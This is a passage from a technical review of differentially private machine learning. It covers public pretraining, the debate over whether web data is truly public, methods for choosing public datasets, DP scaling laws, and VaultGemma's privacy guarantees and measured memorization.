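The difference in distance is weak evidence, because one model took 20 times as many noisy steps as the other. Noise alone would move a model about √20 ≈ 4.5 times as far in 20,000 steps as in 1,000, since random steps partly cancel. The ratio would be even larger because the longer run needs more noise per step. Ganesh and colleagues tuned both recipes for the lowest error rate, which makes the comparison fair in practice but doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

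Noise explains the ridge less easily, but ridges are also common between ordinary networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that a straight path between independently trained networks often crosses a severe barrier. Straight paths usually keep the loss low only if the networks shared their early training or one network's neurons are reordered. Watson and colleagues found barriers between ordinary SGD runs with equally low losses, so a different basin isn't necessarily a worse one. A useful control would be a non-private model trained on the same 90% of the data for 20,000 steps. If a ridge also separated that model from the reference model, privacy noise would not be the reason.

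Ganesh and colleagues mapped the loss using only 128 recordings. They used the same recordings at every point, so sampling error probably didn't create a tall ridge, though it could distort small features. The map is also only a two-dimensional slice through a space with millions of dimensions, so it can't rule out a low path around the ridge.

Later work on non-private training supports part of the hypothesis. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), pairs of networks shared the first few epochs of training and then trained separately. A fairly short shared period was enough for both to end up in the same low-loss region, which suggests that training settles into a basin early. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) likewise reports that disturbing training earlier leads to higher barriers. But it also finds higher barriers when fine-tuning starts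 from a later pretraining checkpoint, which counts against the idea that more pretraining fixes a model more firmly in its basin.

Some direct evidence also suggests that private fine-tuning stays close to where it starts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measures the barrier between GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and fine-tuned versions of it. The barrier was 0.012 at ε = 8 and 0.006 at ε = 16, compared with 0.082 without privacy. The private models also had a lower loss than the original, so they had learned something. Watson and colleagues, by contrast, saw DP-SGD leave its basin after ten epochs of ordinary training. GPT-J's far longer pretraining may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this on the same network.

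### Does fine-tuning need only a few directions?

In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu, Thakurta and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation based on gradients rather than basins. The total noise in DP-SGD grows with the number of parameters, but noise in a given direction does little harm if the loss hardly changes along it. If most of the gradient lies in a few directions, the effective size of the problem may be much smaller than the parameter count.

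To make this precise, they define G_k as a limit on the length of the part of the gradient outside k well-chosen directions. For convex losses, they prove that if G_k falls faster than 1/√k, the bound on DP-SGD's error doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

They also ran an experiment, because neural networks don't have convex losses. They fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy was about 90% at ε = 8 and 92% without privacy. They collected the gradients from 2,000 updates and found the directions that accounted for most of the variation. Then they fine-tuned the model again, keeping only the part of each gradient in the top 100 directions. This matched the original accuracy, even though DP-SGD still added noise to all 7 million parameters.

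The experiment is convincing about fine-tuning but doesn't show that pretraining made the gradients low-dimensional. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the gradients of image classifiers come to lie in a small subspace during ordinary training. If gradients also become low-dimensional without pretraining, low dimension alone can't explain why training from scratch does so much worse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully validate the theory.

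Two recent papers apply this idea. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, found that DP noise strengthens the weak directions of the gradient, and that partly reversing this effect makes private fine-tuning converge much faster on models with up to 4 billion parameters. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding noise only within a small, task-specific set of directions.

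Finding the important parameters privately uses some of the privacy budget, and public data may help partly by reducing that use. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) describes a method that first learns which parameters matter and then trains only those. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, using less than 20% of the privacy budget on the first step gave an unreliable ranking of parameters, while using more than 40% left too little for training.

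In *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023) show how public data could supply those directions even when the private task is very different. In their model of linear regression, the public and private tasks share only a k-dimensional subspace. Once they estimate the subspace from public data, the error from private training depends on k instead of the full number of dimensions. They also tested features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, on three datasets of tumor images and satellite photographs. Without further training, CLIP did no better than chance on two of the datasets, yet its features improved the accuracy of private training by up to 67% over training from scratch.

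This explanation is compatible with the theorem by Ganesh and colleagues, in which public data covers p⁴ dimensions and private data only p. The disagreement is over whether pretraining helps mainly by providing a good starting point or by simplifying the remaining problem.

### Curvature as another explanation

The harm from noise also depends on how sharply the loss curves. *DP-SelFT* (2026) bounds the damage from noise in a single training step by assuming the worst possible curvature in every direction, and this bound grows with the number of trainable parameters. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Flat directions add almost nothing to this sum, so a model with millions of parameters can tolerate noise if most directions are flat.

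Bu and colleagues measured the trace while training a vision transformer from scratch and while fine-tuning one of the same type. The trace fell quickly during fine-tuning, but in training from scratch it rose within the first five epochs and stayed high until about epoch 40. Comparing the two gives better evidence about the effect of pretraining than measuring fine-tuning alone.

It also suggests that private training should make good progress at first and then slow down, whereas Ganesh and colleagues expect noise to do the most harm at the beginning. Fast early progress doesn't rule out a bad choice of basin, but it suggests that public training should continue past the first few epochs. Bu and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet, by treating 10% of the data as public and then continuing privately on the rest. The model reached 41.5% accuracy at ε = 8.

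## What counts as public data, and can private training now do without it?

All of these pretraining results assume that nobody in the public data needs protection. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) dispute this in *Position*, which won a best paper award at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. They argue that data can be easy to find online and still be sensitive.

Their main example is an invented company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chat messages with a very strong DP guarantee, ε = 0.1. A user named Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company replies that it kept its promise, because the number came from GPT-2's pretraining data, which DP never covered. GPT-2 really had memorized the number, which Peter W. had once included in a report to the government. The same pretraining data also contained a transcript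 of several thousand chat messages about politics, whose writers had not published them and probably didn't know that anyone had recorded them.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can add to the harm done by whoever put the information online, because it can spread that information much further and into new contexts. They compare this to doxing, which hurts people even when it only gathers details that a determined searcher could have found. They also worry that people who see a "private" model leak will stop trusting DP in places where it covers everyone, such as the US census. A company could solve part of the problem by saying that its guarantee covers only the chat messages, but this wouldn't help Peter W.

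The objection applies to most of the public data in this line of work. Places365 is probably one of the milder cases, since it shows landscapes and buildings, although photographs of public places often include passers-by. JFT is harder to defend. Google collected its images from the web and never released them, so outsiders can't check what they show. ImageNet, which stands in for the private data, is available to any researcher, so it is more accessible than the "public" JFT. GPT-2, the model that had memorized Peter W.'s number, is also the pretrained model in Ganesh and colleagues' main example.

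Ganesh and colleagues accept all these concerns and call their work complementary. This is reasonable, because their theorem is about how much public data helps, not who may use it. They also mention a less troubling source, a small amount of data from consenting users. But consent has to be specific. Tramèr and colleagues point out that people who agree to share data "to improve this product" may expect its developer, but not every other user, to see the data.

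### Is the public data too close to the private task?

Even if public data raised no privacy concerns, it might be less useful than it appears on the benchmarks. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet can recognize cats before private training starts. CLIP classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without training on any of them, which amounts to ε = 0. BASIC-L reaches 85.7% on ImageNet, also without training on that dataset. The best private results with JFT are only one to three points higher, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

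Tramèr and colleagues list the Places365 experiment among the benchmarks they question, but their criticism fits it less well. Fixed Places365 features gave weak results even without privacy, so there was plenty left to learn from the private data.

In practice, the benefit of public pretraining depends on whether sensitive tasks, such as diagnosis, resemble anything on the public web. A pretrained model needs little private training for tasks that do, but pretraining may not help much with the rest. Berrada and colleagues got close to the best non-private results on chest X-rays after pretraining on ordinary images. Tramèr and colleagues count this as evidence for the optimistic view, but they note that no private model was trained from scratch for comparison, so the contribution of pretraining is unclear.

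Thaker and colleagues made that comparison when they tested CLIP features on tumor images and satellite photographs. Aerial and satellite images make up only about 0.03% of the pretraining data, yet the features helped on all three datasets. Training only the last layer also beat fine-tuning the whole network, by more than 50% at every ε on RESISC45, one of the satellite datasets.

The gain was much smaller on the tumor images, the only medical task, at most about 4%. The large gains on satellite images may partly reflect a weak baseline. All the private runs used batches of 32, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had found that batches of thousands help a great deal when training a whole network. The study also doesn't address the privacy objection, since the features came from part of LAION-5B, a web dataset that its creators took down because it had inadvertently indexed child sexual abuse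 material.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (March 2026) gives more reason for caution, because it found that private fine-tuning gets worse as the public and private features diverge. In its bound, the mismatch affects only the starting loss, whose influence shrinks exponentially during fine-tuning. But longer fine-tuning requires more noise, so a bad start still lowers accuracy. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, networks were pretrained on upright images and then privately fine-tuned on rotated ones. ResNet-18 reached 91% accuracy with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. A simpler network fell only from 70% to 49%, so the network that gained more from similar public data also lost more when the data differed. It is hard to tell whether pretraining was ever worse than none without a network trained from scratch on the same rotated images.

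Model size raises a separate privacy problem. The best private ImageNet models had over 250 million parameters, about ten times as many as MobileBERT, a language model designed for phones. If a model is too big for a phone, its users have to send their photographs or messages to a company's servers, and DP for the training data doesn't protect what they send. Thaker and colleagues reply that training just the last layer takes far less computing power, but someone still has to run the whole network on every image. Smaller models have improved since 2022, so the objection is probably weaker now for simple tasks.

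### Choosing public data privately

Ganesh and colleagues left open how best to use public data that may be far from the private task. Their theorem for mismatched data shows that pretraining can help, but not how to pick a dataset. Trying several and keeping the best would cost privacy, like any other tuning on private data. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, propose a cheaper method called DP-MixMin, which learns how much of each public dataset to use:

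1. Set aside part of the private data for choosing the mixture.
2. Train a small "proxy" model on each public dataset, using no private data.
3. Give every proxy equal weight, and use the weighted average of their predictions on each private example that was set aside.
4. For each example, compute how changing the weights would change the error. Clip these gradients, add noise to their sum, and shift weight toward the proxies that predict better. Repeat steps 3 and 4.
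5. Pretrain the real model on the public datasets, sampling from each in proportion to its final weight.
6. Fine-tune the model with DP-SGD on the rest of the private data.

Step 4 adds noise to only one number per public dataset, compared with millions in ordinary private training. If the proxies are good enough, finding the weights is also a convex problem, so the optimization can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The two private stages use separate records, so the total ε is the larger of their two values rather than their sum, but this split leaves less data for fine-tuning.

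Chen and colleagues tested this on the NIH chest X-ray dataset, with 14 diseases to detect. They measured macro AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random image with a disease above a random image without it, averaged over the diseases. Guessing scores 0.5. With CheXpert, another X-ray collection, as the public source, DP-MixMin beat an equal mixture by 0.037 at ε = 1 and 0.029 at ε = 5. It reached 0.711 at ε = 1, while choosing the mixture without privacy gave 0.712.

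They also tested it on about 80,000 Enron emails from 148 people, with a privacy guarantee that covered all of each person's messages. The public data came from 16 parts of the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. At ε = 1, it fell 16%, from 19.88 with the equal mixture to 16.78 with the chosen one. Relaxing ε to 5 lowered the equal mixture's perplexity only to 18.24, so choosing better public data helped more than weakening the privacy guarantee. Using 30% of the emails to choose the mixture worked better than using 10%, although the results at 10% varied widely between runs.

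These are more realistic private tasks than CIFAR-10, but the X-ray test provides little evidence about public data that differs greatly from the private data, because both datasets are chest X-rays. It also shows that the same dataset can be treated as public or sensitive, since its public data is CheXpert, which Tramèr and colleagues had suggested as an example of sensitive data for better private benchmarks. The Common Pile raises fewer copyright concerns than most web text, but an open license on a document doesn't mean that everyone named in it has consented.

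### Making the pretraining private

Another possibility is to protect the pretraining data. In *Training Large ASR Encoders with Differential Privacy* (2024), Chauhan, Chien, Thakurta and colleagues use DP to pretrain a speech recognition encoder, the part that turns sound into useful features, and assume that the fine-tuning data is public. Liu, Wang, Thakurta and colleagues follow the usual order in *Differentially Private Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning for Large ASR Models* (2024), where the encoder learns from public speech and the fine-tuning is private. Private pretraining makes sense if the large collection of recordings is sensitive and a smaller set with transcripts is not, but it still needs public data for fine-tuning.

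Scale is the main obstacle to private pretraining for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how privacy changes the best use of computing power. They trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with up to 778 million parameters and at 18 levels of noise, then estimated the loss for other combinations of model size, batch size and training length.

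The best private models were much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without it. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, but private training with ε between 1 and 10 usually worked best with 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter.

With 100 million people in the dataset and ε = 1, more computing power also helped little beyond about 10²⁰ operations. Larger batches reduce the noise relative to the signal at first, but eventually the amount of data and the privacy budget limit further gains. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations.

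Google then trained a model of that size, VaultGemma, entirely with DP. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Thakurta isn't listed as a contributor to the model or an author of the scaling laws, but the privacy calculation uses a definition from a 2021 paper he co-wrote. The training data was the 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and science articles used to train the ordinary Gemma 2 27B model. Google treated all of this data as private, so VaultGemma had no public pretraining. Only the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, came from earlier, non-private work.

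This worked largely because the batches were huge. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences, with a noise multiplier of 0.61. For a billion parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 0.61 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 19,400 in units of the clipping norm, while the signal can reach 518,000. In the ten-epoch ImageNet run, which used batches of 1,024, the noise was longer than the maximum possible signal. Training used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips and, by the usual estimate, about 3 × 10²³ operations.

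VaultGemma is still well behind a recent non-private model of similar size. These are percentages of correct answers:

| | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

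Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in a blog post, also titled *VaultGemma*, that privately trained models now match non-private models from about five years earlier. This is roughly fair, though GPT-2 is clearly ahead on HellaSwag. Gemma 3 and VaultGemma differ in more than privacy, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of DP.

The large gap on TriviaQA fits other evidence on how DP affects factual knowledge. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* compares articles that different models wrote about given topics. VaultGemma's articles were less accurate than those of the ordinary Gemma models, including one trained on the same data, though that model has twice as many parameters. In separate fine-tuning tests, a model trained with DP had to see a fact several times before learning it at all.

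No privately pretrained language model larger than VaultGemma seems to have appeared in 2026. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first such model with a billion parameters, and the hallucination study still used it as the example of private pretraining in September.

### Did VaultGemma memorize anything?

Sinha and colleagues at Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and had it continue the text. They counted a sample as memorized if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly or with edits to at most 10% of them. They found no memorization in VaultGemma, but some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested.

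In a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi found much more memorization. They used the same prompt length but chose text that a model was likely to memorize. Their 14,460 sequences each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and each opening has only one continuation there. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the continuations exactly, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five tries at each sequence, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. In one case it produced the second half of a SHA1 hash, a string of characters that nobody could guess from context.

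Diwan and colleagues couldn't see VaultGemma's training data, so they don't know how often it contained each sequence. When they asked the model for contact details for common first names, 2 of 200 answers matched real people, but they say this isn't calibrated evidence of memorization. The hash is harder to explain without memorization than these matches are.

The two findings are compatible. Google mostly tested text that was unlikely to recur, where a guarantee for each sequence is strongest. When the same text appears in k sequences, the guarantee for that text weakens to kε, and δ grows as well. With ε = 2, an observer who starts with even odds that a particular sequence was in the data can reach odds of at most about 7 to 1. If the text appears in five sequences, the limit is about 22,000 to 1. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, not counting copies elsewhere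 on the web, and its guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. These limits are worst cases, but they are loose enough to allow what Diwan and colleagues found.

Tramèr and colleagues had warned in 2022 that protecting individual sentences isn't enough unless someone first removes repeated references to the same sensitive information. VaultGemma's guarantee would protect Peter W.'s phone number well if it appeared in only one sequence, but the protection could be weak if many pages listed it. The chat transcript would also be a problem, because its several thousand messages would fill many sequences and the same personal details could appear in several of them.

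Sinha and McKenna say that user-level DP would be better wherever data is clearly linked to users. Such links are rare in web text but exist in a company's own chat logs. Even then, McKenna and colleagues estimate that the company might need a billion users to train a model of this size well.
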